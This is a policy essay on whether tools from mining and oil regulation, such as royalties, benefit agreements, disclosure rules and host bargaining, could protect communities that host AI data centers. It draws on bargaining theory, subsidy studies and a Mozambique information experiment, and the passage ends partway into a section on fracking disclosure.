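# Governing where AI data centers are built: what mining and oil regulation can teach

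## How mine deals and data-center deals work

A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies have built very large ones to meet demand for cloud services and artificial intelligence. The University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026) uses the industry term "hyperscale" for sites with more than 5,000 servers. One proposed for Saline Township, Michigan, would need 1,400 megawatts of power. All the power plants in the state can generate about 32,000 megawatts.

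Mining, oil and gas companies, known together as the extractive industries, have long made similar requests of the places where they work. They invest heavily in one place, sell what they produce elsewhere, and leave some of the harm behind. The host of such a project is the national, state or local government, or the community, where the company builds. Local harm is harm to people near the site, such as polluted or scarce water, dirty air, noise, higher bills, lost land or violence. Hosts of mines and oil fields have developed rules and contracts to deal with this harm, and a growing number of writers and legislators want to borrow them for data centers. Whether they should depends on whether the rules reduced local harm, which a rule can fail to do even when it produces reports, revenue and goodwill.

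### A mine, from licence to closure

In most countries the state owns the minerals underground, whoever owns the surface. Governments hold the mineral rights on more than 90% of Canada's land, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Exploration and Mining Guide for Aboriginal Communities* (2013). A prospector who finds promising rock there registers a claim, which gives an exclusive right to explore but no title to the land. The holder must spend a minimum sum on exploration and file public reports, or the rights return to the state. Prospectors work in secret until they have the claim, but after that the project is on record, and residents may notice helicopters and drilling crews. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 mineral showings become a mine, and a promising one usually takes at least seven to ten years to become one.

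During those years the company samples soil, water, plants and wildlife. These baseline studies give everyone a starting point for measuring later damage and go into an environmental assessment. Most mineral-rich countries require approval of that assessment before they grant a mining licence or let construction start, according to Mining Journal's *Global Finance Report 2022* (2022).

The fiscal terms of a mine deal can include royalties, income tax, customs duties and state equity, which is a government shareholding in the mine. All four have headings in the African Mining Legislation Atlas, a reference for people drafting mining laws. A royalty is a payment to the owner of a resource, usually a share of the value or volume extracted. American states levy a similar charge, the severance tax, on extracted resources. Wyoming's rate on surface coal fell from 6.5% to 6% in July 2025, according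 to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming tax structure, rates and collections* (2025). Coal with a taxable value of $100 million therefore yields $6 million even in a year when the mine loses money, whereas an income tax would yield nothing that year. Ideally, a host government would tax rent, the profit above what an investor needs to go ahead, because it can take that part without losing the project. However, rent is much harder to observe from outside than tonnage.

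Some states put the terms for a single mine into a contract. The model contract in the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Mining Development Agreement* (2025) grants the company exclusive rights to extract and sell minerals and sets out the company's obligations to the state and local communities.

Separately, the company may sign a community development agreement, a contract with nearby communities on benefits and protections. The Canadian version, the impact and benefit agreement, is usually signed at the development stage and covers jobs, training, contracts for local firms and funding. A good-practice guide from Natural Resources Canada includes fewer disruptions and calmer investors among companies' reasons to sign. On Indigenous land, the stricter standard of free, prior and informed consent should apply, meaning that Indigenous peoples should agree to a project before it starts, knowing what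 it involves. The law can require much less. According to the 2013 Canadian guide for Aboriginal communities, prospectors can stake claims on public land those communities traditionally use.

A mine closes after it has stopped earning money, so regulators may require a cleanup bond, which is money or a guarantee that the company provides in advance to pay for closing and repairing the site. In Kentucky, where cleanup money was missing, many coal companies went bankrupt and left stripped land unrepaired, according to *Are data centers the new coal mines of Kentucky?* from LexingtonKY.news. Solvent owners also struggle to hand a site back, and SRK Consulting warns in *Integrating Closure Thinking* that their obligations last well past the end of production.

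### A data center, from site search to new chips

A data-center developer looks for a large plot near fast fiber-optic cable and a transmission line with spare capacity. If water will cool the servers, the site also needs a water source. A broker may do the first scouting. Wicks, in *Data Center Development*, describes how the broker checks land and power, takes an option on the parcel (a right to buy it later on agreed terms) and offers the site to data-center companies, which then make their own checks. An option is a private contract, so this stage can happen without the public record that a mining claim creates.

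Local officials often learn of a planned data center under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing facts about it. Greg LeRoy's *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (2026) cites an academic's finding that 25 of the 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed an NDA.

Meanwhile the developer asks the utility for power. Orrick's *Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the usual reliability target as 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, and says a hyperscale grid connection can take months or years. Operators install banks of backup generators to meet this target, and the generators emit soot and other pollutants each time they are tested. Many utilities now put data centers on a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very big electricity users and often includes minimum payments,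 collateral and exit fees.

The developer will also want a tax abatement, a reduction or cancellation of tax for a set period. According to the Michigan guide, 36 states have incentive laws for data centers. Michigan's newest exemption frees equipment from sales and use tax until 2050 if the company invests at least $250 million in equipment and creates 30 well-paid jobs. Local governments can cut property tax as well. Some recover part of the lost revenue through a negotiated payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends that Congress require one on public land, where state and local taxes do not apply. Abatements run from 10 to 50 years, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026), so some may outlast the data center.

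Many residents first hear of a proposed data center at the zoning stage. Local codes usually allow a use either by right, so that no elected body votes on the individual project, or only by conditional use or special exception, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025). Harrisonburg, Virginia, dropped by-right approval for data centers in its industrial zones and now requires a special permit, which gives officials discretion and the public a say. In Maryland, a rezoning takes 12 to 24 months and a later site plan another six to nine, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). At this stage a city or county can ask for a community benefits agreement (CBA), the data-center equivalent of the mining contract. For example, the CBA in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, caps daily water use.

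Company representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that one data center building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. About 50 people work full time in a finished building of 250,000 square feet, and half of them are contractors.

A data center's taxable value falls as its servers age. Michigan's assessors count most server equipment at 60% of its installed cost in the first year and 8% when it is seven years old. Servers that cost $1 billion therefore enter the tax roll at $600 million and fall to about $80 million, until the operator replaces them with new ones that are again counted at 60%. Each time the servers need replacing, the operator can also decide whether to stay. That complicates the obsolescing bargain, the idea that bargaining power shifts from investor to host once the investor has sunk money into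 the site.

| | Typical mine | Typical hyperscale data center |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Ore, which lies in one place | Grid capacity that is available soon; suitable land; in dry areas, water |
| Who owns it | Usually the state | Utilities and private landowners; the host controls permits |
| Payments to the host | Royalty or severance tax, income tax, sometimes a state shareholding, community payments | Property tax, any sales tax still due, sometimes a PILOT or CBA payment |
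| Payments from the host | Exploration tax incentives, sometimes roads or power lines | Sales-tax exemptions, property-tax abatements, sometimes infrastructure |
| Jobs that last | Often hundreds, until the ore runs out | About 50 per building |
| Local harms | Polluted water, dust, lost land, displacement, sometimes violence | Noise, generator exhaust, water use, higher power bills, lost farmland |
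| How long the site lasts | Often decades, with cleanup duties beyond | Possibly decades for the building; several years for the servers |

Differences in ownership make mining law awkward to copy for data centers. A government that owns the ore can sell it and set a price, but a county that hosts servers owns neither the electricity nor the computing, and it often pays to attract the servers.

### Three ways to protect a host

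Hosts of mines and oil fields have tried three kinds of mechanism: transparency rules, benefit-sharing agreements and host-government bargaining. Transparency rules are meant to reduce harm by giving residents, journalists and courts the facts they need to stop or punish it. The basic form is the disclosure mandate, a legal duty to publish specified facts about a site, a payment or a contract. The best-known scheme is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), whose member countries publish what companies pay and what governments receive. Benefit-sharing agreements are meant to reduce harm by binding the company to limit it or to compensate the people who bear it. Host-government bargaining is meant to work earlier, with the host withholding land, permits or power until the company accepts protections and pays its share. The bluntest bargaining tool is a moratorium, a temporary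 halt on new applications or permits.

Each of these can fail. Residents may have the facts but no power to act on them. A community fund may pay for a sports field but leave the generators running as before. A government that bargains well may spend the proceeds in the capital.

### Who thinks the mining tools transfer

Some writers want data centers to pay royalties like those oil companies pay. In Common Dreams' *The AI Industry Must Take Responsibility for the Communities It’s Destroying*, an anthropologist who studies American corporations argues that data centers behave like an extractive industry, enriching investors while burdening neighbors, and that royalties would return some of the wealth. *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, from the newsletter Polimetrics, develops the idea, using severance taxes and the Alaska Permanent Fund as models. Alaska invests part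 of its oil royalties and pays every qualifying resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024. The newsletter favors a share of revenue over a share of profit because a company can shrink a single facility's profit through internal debt and transfer prices. It also concedes that the comparison with extraction is imperfect and that states compete for these projects.

Virginia already has something close to a royalty. In June 2026 its legislature approved a tax on data centers' electricity use, the first of its kind according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years from July 2026. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. A coal royalty rises with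 every ton, but the state keeps at most $600 million a year from this tax and refunds the rest to the operators. The money goes to the state's general fund, with no share reserved for the counties affected by the data centers' noise. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption, which LeRoy says is costing the state $1.9 billion this year, more than three times the cap.

Other proposals would also send the money away from the site. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) describes Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax as a charge on gross receipts. It would raise federal revenue, partly to support workers whom AI displaces. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, proposes charging AI data centers a few dollars per megawatt-hour and paying every citizen an equal dividend. Both plans might be fair to the country but would do little for families living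 next to the generators.

Others borrow an idea from mining that involves no tax. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, trace the "social license" to the 1990s, when mining and energy companies found that communities could delay or stop projects that had every legal permit. The term means informal acceptance of a project by the people who live with its consequences, who can also withdraw it. Verhulst and Chwalisz would seek it through citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents studies the plan, hears experts and makes recommendations. They cite a New York assembly on the reuse of data, which suggests that residents can handle technical questions but doesn't show whether a developer would move a substation on their recommendation. IHRB, a human-rights institute, is less hopeful about consultation in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), since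 companies gather information from residents and share no power with them. It favors enforceable CBAs but cautions that communities differ greatly in their ability to negotiate them. Brookings also wants binding, public CBAs, and cites a proposal for a local fund that would receive at least 0.5% of an operator's gross revenue each year.

LeRoy doubts that a hyperscale site can yield real community benefits under present law. His organization, the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, co-published the first manual on CBAs 25 years ago, but he argues that data centers' harms are too many and too large for local extras to offset, and that developers will use the agreements to make bad deals look good. States lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar in data-center tax breaks, he writes. The lower figure matches JLARC's estimate for Virginia, which GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026)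 reports as 48 cents returned per dollar exempted. Before anyone discusses local benefits, LeRoy wants states to repeal the exemptions, put data centers in their own electricity rate class, ban NDAs and require 90 days' notice with three hearings. His case is strong because a county could not write most of these measures into a contract.

A last group sees no need to draw on mining law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers* argues that data centers' environmental impact is comparable to that of other industries, and that large-load tariffs, approved in 30 states by its count, can already protect other customers. It compares data centers' water use of 628 million gallons a day with 4 billion for mining. Much of the data-center figure is water used at power plants, and national totals are a poor guide to local harm. The Michigan guide notes that the sites using the most water can each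 need five million gallons a day. The *North Dakota Model Data Center Zoning Ordinance* also treats data centers like other industries, permitting them in industrial districts. Planners only partly agree. The buildings may look like light industry, but the American Planning Association's *Zoning for Data Centers and Cryptocurrency Mining* points to their unusual electricity and water use, noise and low employment, and Smart Growth America's *Data centers are here and more are coming* concludes that current zoning codes are not ready for them.

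### What the evidence can settle

These camps disagree partly about facts, and the evidence on those facts varies in strength. Bargaining theory can predict when a host should be strong or weak, but only when the host and company roughly fit its assumptions. Experiments that give information to some communities and not others can isolate the effect of that information, though the result may hold only for the place and period of the trial. Country comparisons cover many governments but have trouble separating the effect of joining EITI from the effect of whatever made a government willing to join. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places affected by a rule with the change in similar places that were not. It comes closer to showing cause and effect, provided both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

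Case studies of mining agreements can show how a clause worked in practice, but not how often such clauses work. The text of a data-center agreement shows what the company promised, and other evidence is needed to establish whether it delivered. Records of NDAs and resource reports show what officials and companies withheld, but give only weak evidence of what residents would have done with the information. Utility filings document how regulators divided the costs, though what households would have paid without the data center can only be estimated. Histories of national bargaining give the order of events in a handful of countries, and several explanations usually fit. Votes and polls measure opposition well, but they don't show whether a rejected project was abandoned or moved to the next county.

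## What bargaining theory predicts for mines and data centers

Bargaining theory starts from what each side would have if the talks failed. A company choosing where to build compares its expected profit at a site with its expected profit at the next-best one. The difference is the site's rent, and it is the most the host can take, whether as tax, royalties, a community fund or costly protections for neighbors. If the host asks for more, the company does better by leaving. A data center may earn enormous profits and still offer its host little rent, because it could earn nearly as much elsewhere.

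### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a mine is worth 100 to its owner at one deposit and 20 at the next-best deposit, after all costs except payments to the host. The host of the first deposit can take up to 80. Suppose a data center is also worth 100 at its best site, but 92 at a rival site with similar land and power. The host of the best site can take no more than 8, although the two projects are equally profitable.

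Now suppose power will reach the rival site years late, which lowers the data center's value there to 60. The limit rises to 40, although nothing has changed at the host's site.

A host also has a minimum. If people near the data center value the harm they bear at 12, they need at least 12 in payments to be no worse off. With a limit of 8, no deal can satisfy both sides as long as the harm stays at 12, and the host should refuse. With a limit of 40, any payment between 12 and 40 leaves both sides better off, provided the money reaches the people who bear the harm. Where they settle in that range depends on each side's patience, information and skill.

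Reducing the harm can sometimes make a deal possible when compensation alone cannot. If the company could spend 3 on quieter cooling to cut the harm from 12 to 4, the most it would pay the host would fall from 8 to 5, which would still cover the remaining harm. A host with little bargaining power should therefore look for cheap protections before it asks for cash.

### How large the real gaps are

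*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. It estimated that a data center in the United States would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The United Arab Emirates came out only 3.5% ahead of the United States, leaving aside the war with Iran. The next-best site for an American project may be in the next county, with an even smaller difference in value. The World Bank calls computing power "highly tradable across borders", which widens a company's choice of sites, although some customers will want their computing done nearby.

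Time makes a bigger difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs the American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. At that rate, the invented fall from 92 to 60 would take roughly six years of delay, far more than the usual gap between countries. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. That 18-month difference would cost about 8% of the data center's value, so the lower limit in the example is more realistic than the higher one. But the estimates rest on uncertain revenue forecasts, and a company racing to train a better AI model may lose more from a delay than the price of renting chips suggests.

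Losing typical state tax incentives would cost the same data center $338 million. A host whose site can get power a year before its closest rival could therefore refuse to grant these tax breaks and still be the better choice by about $210 million. But a county seldom controls the grid. It can speed up its own permits, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as paying for grid upgrades. They also acknowledge that a shortened review might miss environmental risks, so a county that uses faster permits to attract a data center could leave its residents less protected.

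### When hosts bid against each other

Competition can push the limit below zero. If the rival site offers the invented data center a tax break of 15, the project is worth 107 there, and the host has to pay 7 to match it. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, models American subsidy deals as an English auction, in which bidders raise their offers until only one remains. The winning state has to match the runner-up's subsidy, adjusted for any difference in what the firm would earn at the two sites. She finds that states "compete away the surplus", leaving all the rent to the firms.

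Her plain-language summary, Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, puts the cost of about 400 subsidy deals between 2002 and 2017 at $40 billion. In return, the states gained about $13 billion, measured by how much they valued the projects. About half of the firms would have gone elsewhere without subsidies. Moving them raised the combined total of firm profits and state valuations by about 4%, or 1.2% after the cost of site consultants. But the valuations are officials' own, and governors facing re-election were willing to pay more for a factory. These totals include harm to neighbors only as far as officials cared about it.

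Some governments pay for decisions that companies have already made. Jensen (2017), in *Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations*, studied a Texas program that cut school property taxes for large investments. The state made up most of the school districts' lost revenue, and companies gave the districts part of their tax savings in return for approval. The districts had almost nothing to lose, so they could press for a large share, and a company's only real threat was to build elsewhere. Jensen used the share to measure how believable that threat was. A consultant who had worked on most of the early deals could name only four of 35 projects that had needed the tax break. Those four gave the districts between nothing and 7% of their savings, while the average was 31%.

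Jensen extended the pattern to 257 projects and estimated that 15% or fewer came to Texas because of the program. One successful application covered a wind farm that was already three years old. The estimate relies on a few experts' opinions, and about three-quarters of the projects were wind farms or oil and gas plants, many of which needed Texas wind or the Gulf Coast. Data centers can choose among more places, so the share that comes because of a tax break could be higher. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, call the broader evidence on this question mixed. They find some direct job gains from attracting a firm but no strong evidence of faster growth in the wider local economy.

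Companies have good reason to hide how their sites compare. Jensen recounts that South Carolina raised its offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a bid, although BMW's internal documents show that Nebraska was never a contender. In the invented example, a company that persuades the host that its rival site is worth 92, when it is worth 60, can keep 32 that the host might have had. Secrecy makes this kind of bluff easier. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* says that secretive site selection creates a fear of missing out, which weakens local governments' leverage, and leads to talks that add community benefits only at the end.

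### After the company has built

The idea of the obsolescing bargain comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how a company loses its advantage over a host country. At first, the company can choose among countries or has skills the host lacks, so the host offers good terms. The company then sinks money into assets it cannot take away. Local firms learn the business, and the host needs the company less. If the mine is more profitable than anyone expected, the old terms begin to look like a bad deal for the host. The government raises taxes, adds conditions or, in the extreme case, seizes the mine.

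The shift can be large. Suppose the hypothetical mine cost 50 to build and the company could recover none of it by leaving. Before construction, the company would have left if the host had asked for more than 80. After construction, the 50 is gone whether the company stays or leaves, so the host could take up to 130 before leaving became the better choice.

A company that expects to lose its profits to the host government after building will invest less, demand better terms at the start or stay away. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that the company also has a motive to meddle in the host's politics.

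Mining and oil companies therefore ask for stabilization clauses, which either freeze the law that applies to a project as it stood at signing or oblige the government to compensate the company for the cost of later laws. An arbitration clause lets the company take a dispute to a tribunal outside the host's own courts. Investment treaties between countries can give foreign companies similar protection. A host may gain from these commitments, because investors who feel safe will accept a lower return. But Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal also show that if a few poor countries sign investment treaties, they could lead all the others to sign, leaving all of them worse off.

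The clause's effect on people near the site depends heavily on which laws it covers. A frozen tax rate can cost them public money. If the clause also covers environmental law, it can make it expensive for the government to tighten a dust or noise limit after the harm becomes clear.

American data centers can get similar protection without a stabilization clause. A tax abatement fixes part of the company's tax bill for its term, and permits give a developer rights under the rules in force when officials issue them, as Miklian (2026) notes in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to lock in tax breaks for decades, because AI may change the economy quickly in that time.

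Later research found that bargains seldom obsolesced. Vernon's model fitted the seizures of mines and oil fields in the 1970s, but it fitted manufacturing much less well, especially high-tech manufacturing. According to Eden and colleagues, factories were smaller and easier to move than mines, and hosts struggled to copy the companies' know-how. A company that kept bringing in new investment also gave the government a reason to treat it well. Foreign carmakers in Mexico had the least bargaining power on arrival, when they needed access to the market, and gained more as they built ties with local firms. Allies could help even in mining. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott had allies in Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing.

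### What happens when the chips need replacing

A data center is partly like a mine and partly like a high-tech factory. The land, building, substation and grid link stay where they are, but the servers can be trucked away. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost, according to a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. They assume in their own model that operators replace the chips every four years.

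Suppose the invented data center cost 50 to build, like the mine, with 10 spent on the building and grid link and 40 on servers that can be resold for half their price. If the company left just after opening, it would lose 30, made up of the 10 spent on the building and grid link and 20 on the servers. Adding the original gap of 8 gives 38, the most the host could take, which is far less than the 130 it could take from the mine. The servers then lose value whether the company stays or leaves. By the time it is ready to replace them, it would lose only the 10 spent on the building and grid link by leaving, so the most the host could take falls to 18.

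A chip refresh therefore weakens the host's bargaining position, unless power is scarce. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, argues that nearly all sites are short of power. The scarce asset is then the right to draw electricity, and an operator will eventually retire old chips because new ones could earn more from the same power. The operator then has a strong reason to install the new chips at its existing site. If a new grid connection elsewhere would take years, raising the gap between the sites from 8 to 40, the limit at the refresh is 50.

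The host can use this leverage only if the company needs something from it at that moment. New servers in an existing building may not require a zoning vote, so the host would have to write a review into the original agreement, the tax abatement or the electricity contract.

Jensen's Texas data hint at how a second round of bargaining might go. The chemical company BASF gave a school district 2% of its tax savings for its first project and 27% for an expansion approved seven years later. The Sweetwater wind project gave 5% at first, then 44% and 62% as it spread into neighboring districts. Jensen conjectures that the companies could no longer credibly threaten to build elsewhere. A data-center operator, however, can leave its old chips running and put the new ones somewhere else. The scenario analysis estimates that running older chips, once their owner has paid for them, costs less than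 a third as much as buying and running new ones in 2026.

The operator might also have no reason to renegotiate. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that chips may change quickly or demand may move to other regions, so that a data center stops being useful before its owners have paid off the loans. A host that accepted weak terms, hoping to improve them later, could then find that the company has little left to offer. Settling noise limits and cleanup costs before construction would be safer.

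### Residents who want the project gone

The example treats the host as one party that would welcome the project on good enough terms. Miklian argues that this assumption fails for many data centers. A threat to build elsewhere gives the company leverage over officials who want the investment and tax revenue, but not over residents who oppose the project, because they want it built elsewhere. In the example, neighbors who bear a harm of 12 and receive nothing are better off without the data center, whether the limit is 8 or 40.

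Miklian, however, distinguishes residents who want to keep a data center out from those who want more time to examine it or better terms. A developer's threat to leave should still work on residents who would accept the project on better terms.

Opponents also need control of a decision the company still depends on. State legislatures can take the decision away from a local council, and a pause may come too late. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more in March 2026 but left two projects already in permitting under the old rules. Even if opponents block a project, the harm may just move to another county.

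Delay can also help residents who want better terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $178 million. But a company will put up with the delay only if moving would cost it more. In the example, the rival site is worth 92, so even the threat of an endless moratorium can win the host no more than 8.

### What a royalty could be charged on

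A host with room to bargain still has to decide what to charge for. Ore has a weight, a grade and usually a market price. Polimetrics explains that a severance tax compensates the public for the permanent loss of a resource. A data center extracts nothing comparable. It sells computing, and a company that uses its own data center may have no sales to tax. For such sites, Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the price of renting similar chips as a substitute for revenue.

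A host could do the same, or it could charge for something that it can measure at the site. Each of these bases would give the company a different way to cut its bill:

| Base for the charge | What it measures | How a company could pay less | Likely effect on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts reserved | The site's claim on the grid | Reserve less power, or generate it on site | Frees grid capacity, but may add exhaust from gas turbines |
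| Water drawn | Pressure on the local supply | Use cooling that needs less water | Saves water, but may increase electricity use and fan noise |
| Floor area | The size of the buildings | Pack the servers more tightly | Saves some land and leaves power, water and noise as they were |
| Equipment value | The money invested in servers | Report lower values, or put new servers elsewhere | No direct effect; revenue drops as the servers age |

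Reserved megawatts come closest to measuring what is scarce, and the utility already has to know the figure. Charging for them would also discourage speculative requests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that, according to industry insiders, two-thirds of data centers' power requests disappear when developers have to pay. The charge should cover on-site generation too, or it would reward companies for running gas turbines next to people's homes. Developers of about 30% of planned American data centers already expect to generate some of their own power.

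Virginia's new electricity tax uses a related base. A 100-megawatt site would owe $9.6 million a year. If Phillips-Robins and colleagues are right that such a site can earn nearly $200 million a month when new, that is about 0.4% of its annual revenue at that stage. Over the twelve years that their model covers, a tax at that rate would total about $115 million, or little more than 1% of the data center's value. It would seldom change where a company builds unless two sites were otherwise almost equal.

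None of these bases measures rent. Two data centers can reserve the same number of megawatts even if one could move at little cost and the other could not get power anywhere else for years. A flat rate low enough to keep the mobile one would leave the other's owner with most of its rent. A single statewide rate would at least stop counties from undercutting each other on that charge.

A charge also gives the company a reason to reduce only what the host measures. The host would need an enforceable noise limit to get quieter nights.

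## Experiments and natural experiments on informing communities

A host with too little bargaining power to win a royalty may still get a company to publish facts about its site. Publishing them does the company little harm unless people use the facts against it. It is hard to tell whether publication helps the neighbors just by comparing counties, because a county that demands a lot of information probably also has stricter inspectors and more active residents. Experiments avoid this problem, and natural experiments, in which a law reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to the harm, mostly avoid it. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from a gas region in Mozambique and from American rules on drilling and mining.

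### A gas discovery in northern Mozambique

Companies had found about 180 trillion cubic feet of natural gas off Cabo Delgado, a poor and mostly rural province of Mozambique. According to the International Monetary Fund, the project could bring in $500 billion in tax revenue by 2045, yet many residents had never heard of the discovery. *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2020) followed an information campaign to test whether telling people about the gas would prevent the corruption and violence that often come with such finds. The campaign's sponsors included the provincial government, Christian and Muslim councils, a farmers' union and the Mozambican branch of EITI.

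The researchers randomly selected 206 communities from a list of 454 polling places, sorted them into blocks of four similar communities and randomly assigned treatments within each block. In 50 communities, facilitators informed only the local leader. In 51, they informed citizens as well. In another 50, they informed citizens and also organized a deliberation, in which a committee of about ten residents discussed how to spend the future gas money and sent its priorities to the district administrator. The other 55 communities were the control group, which received nothing. Rural communities within 3 kilometers of one another received the same treatment so that information would not spread between groups.

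The leaders were village and neighborhood chiefs, who draw a state wage and help allocate land. Many residents could not read, so facilitators explained the material aloud in local languages. Where facilitators also informed citizens, they held public meetings, staged a play and took leaflets door to door. In those places, 91% of surveyed households sent someone to a meeting. The campaign covered the size of the discovery, the companies' plans and residents' legal rights, such as compensation for direct harm and priority for jobs. It also described an older gas project in another province that had created few jobs.

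Six months later, in October 2017, extremist groups that recruited locally began a wave of attacks in Cabo Delgado, mainly on civilians. Armand and colleagues could therefore check whether informed communities suffered less. They used two databases of violent events and looked for any event within 5 kilometers of a community between May 2017 and April 2018. Software compiles one of the databases from news reports. When the researchers checked that database's 1,062 entries for the province since 2013, they found 714 to be wrong and could confirm only 238. The estimated effects were similar with the confirmed and unconfirmed entries.

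They measured corruption using behavior as well as surveys. For example, they gave each leader money to buy food for community meetings and later compared the amount with what the leader had spent. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the control group, and the last column combines the communities with and without deliberation.

| Outcome | Source | Control group | Leaders only | Citizens too |
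|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent event within 5 km in the next year | Event databases | 12.7% | No clear change (−4.7) | −8.5 |
| Citizen involved in violence in the past three months | Survey | 18.7% | No clear change (−1.2) | −5.2 |
| Citizen had heard of the gas discovery | Survey | 67.1% | No clear change (−0.3) | +25.1 |
| Share of the meeting money left unspent by the leader | Spending records | 22.7% | +14.4 | No clear change (+0.5) |
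| Citizen gave money to a community project | Survey | 22.3% | No clear change (+5.8) | +15.2 |

A fall of 8.5 percentage points from 12.7% is large, but 12.7% of the control group is only seven communities, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. The result held when the researchers used a radius of 3 or 7 kilometers, and deaths fell too. They found no sign that attackers had moved to uninformed communities, since control communities near the campaign were no more violent than distant ones.

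The experiment provides weaker evidence that informing citizens prevents more violence than informing leaders alone. Violence also appeared to fall in the leaders-only communities, and the difference between the two groups could be chance. The evidence on corruption is much stronger. Leaders kept about 37% of the meeting money when only they received the information, compared with 23% when citizens were informed too. Awareness among citizens in the leaders-only communities did not rise, so the leaders had apparently told hardly anyone. An NDA creates a similar imbalance when a mayor knows about a planned data center and voters do not, although a mayor who faces elections may behave better than a chief who does not.

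When a study compares dozens of outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance. Armand and colleagues corrected for this in two ways, one stricter than the other. The fall in violence remained significant under both corrections, but the rise in the money leaders kept did so only under the looser one. Other signs of favoritism were less robust. The researchers asked leaders to pick five villagers for a reasoning test, with a prize for the community if all five did well. Leaders seemed more likely to pick middling performers when only they had the information, but that result did not remain significant after correction.

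Adding a deliberation committee had little effect beyond that of information alone. Residents of communities with a committee took part in local projects somewhat more than those who had only received the information, but they demanded slightly less of their leaders, and violence was not clearly lower. Armand and colleagues suspect that some citizens thought a few people had captured the committees. These results are a reason to expect less from the citizens' assemblies that some writers want for data centers. However, the committees met to discuss money that was years away, so they had less to decide than an assembly considering a site plan would.

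The reason violence fell is less certain than the fall itself. Informed citizens were more optimistic, and the share who expected their own household to benefit from the gas was 7 percentage points higher among them. Armand and colleagues suggest that people with better prospects had more to lose by joining the violence, and that communities that were used to acting together could protect themselves better. The experiment did not vary hope and organization separately, so it is unclear which mattered. If hope reduced the violence, the effect may not last. In 2017 the government had not decided how to share the revenue with local authorities, and people who expected jobs and money could grow angrier if neither arrived. The violence data end in April 2018, and 3ie's *Breaking the political resource curse in natural gas management in Mozambique*, a brief from one of the study's funders, leaves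 the long-term effects to future research.

The experiment also could not measure pollution. No company had yet sold any of the gas, so there were no operations to cause it. The experiment tested whether people who know about a coming project and about their rights are safer and better governed in the first year.

Experiments elsewhere in Africa have had less encouraging results. Armand and colleagues cite one in Tanzania, where videos about a gas discovery led citizens to expect more corruption but did not change their own willingness to act corruptly. Another, in Ghana and Uganda, tested the theory that people watch their government less closely when it spends oil money instead of their taxes. Participants prompted to think about oil demanded as much accountability as those who had thought about taxes. This is stronger evidence against the theory than against informing people. As Armand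 and colleagues describe them, neither experiment tracked violence or other local harm. In a more encouraging trial in Indonesia, researchers informed people about an aid program meant for them, and local officials then captured substantially less of the aid. The Indonesian and Mozambican campaigns both told people what they were entitled to, which may be easier to act on than news of a discovery.

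### Fracking disclosure and river water

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into dense rock at high pressure. Part of that fluid returns to the surface, followed by very salty water from deep underground, and the operator has to store, treat or dispose of both. Congress exempted most fracking from the federal drinking-water rules on underground injection, so operators had no general duty to disclose the chemicals they used. Between 2010 and 2015, one state after another began to require disclosure. Operators of new wells had to publish their names, each well's exact location, the dates, the amount of water and the chemicals, usually within 30 to 120 days of starting or completing the well. Most of these disclosures go to FracFocus, a public website.

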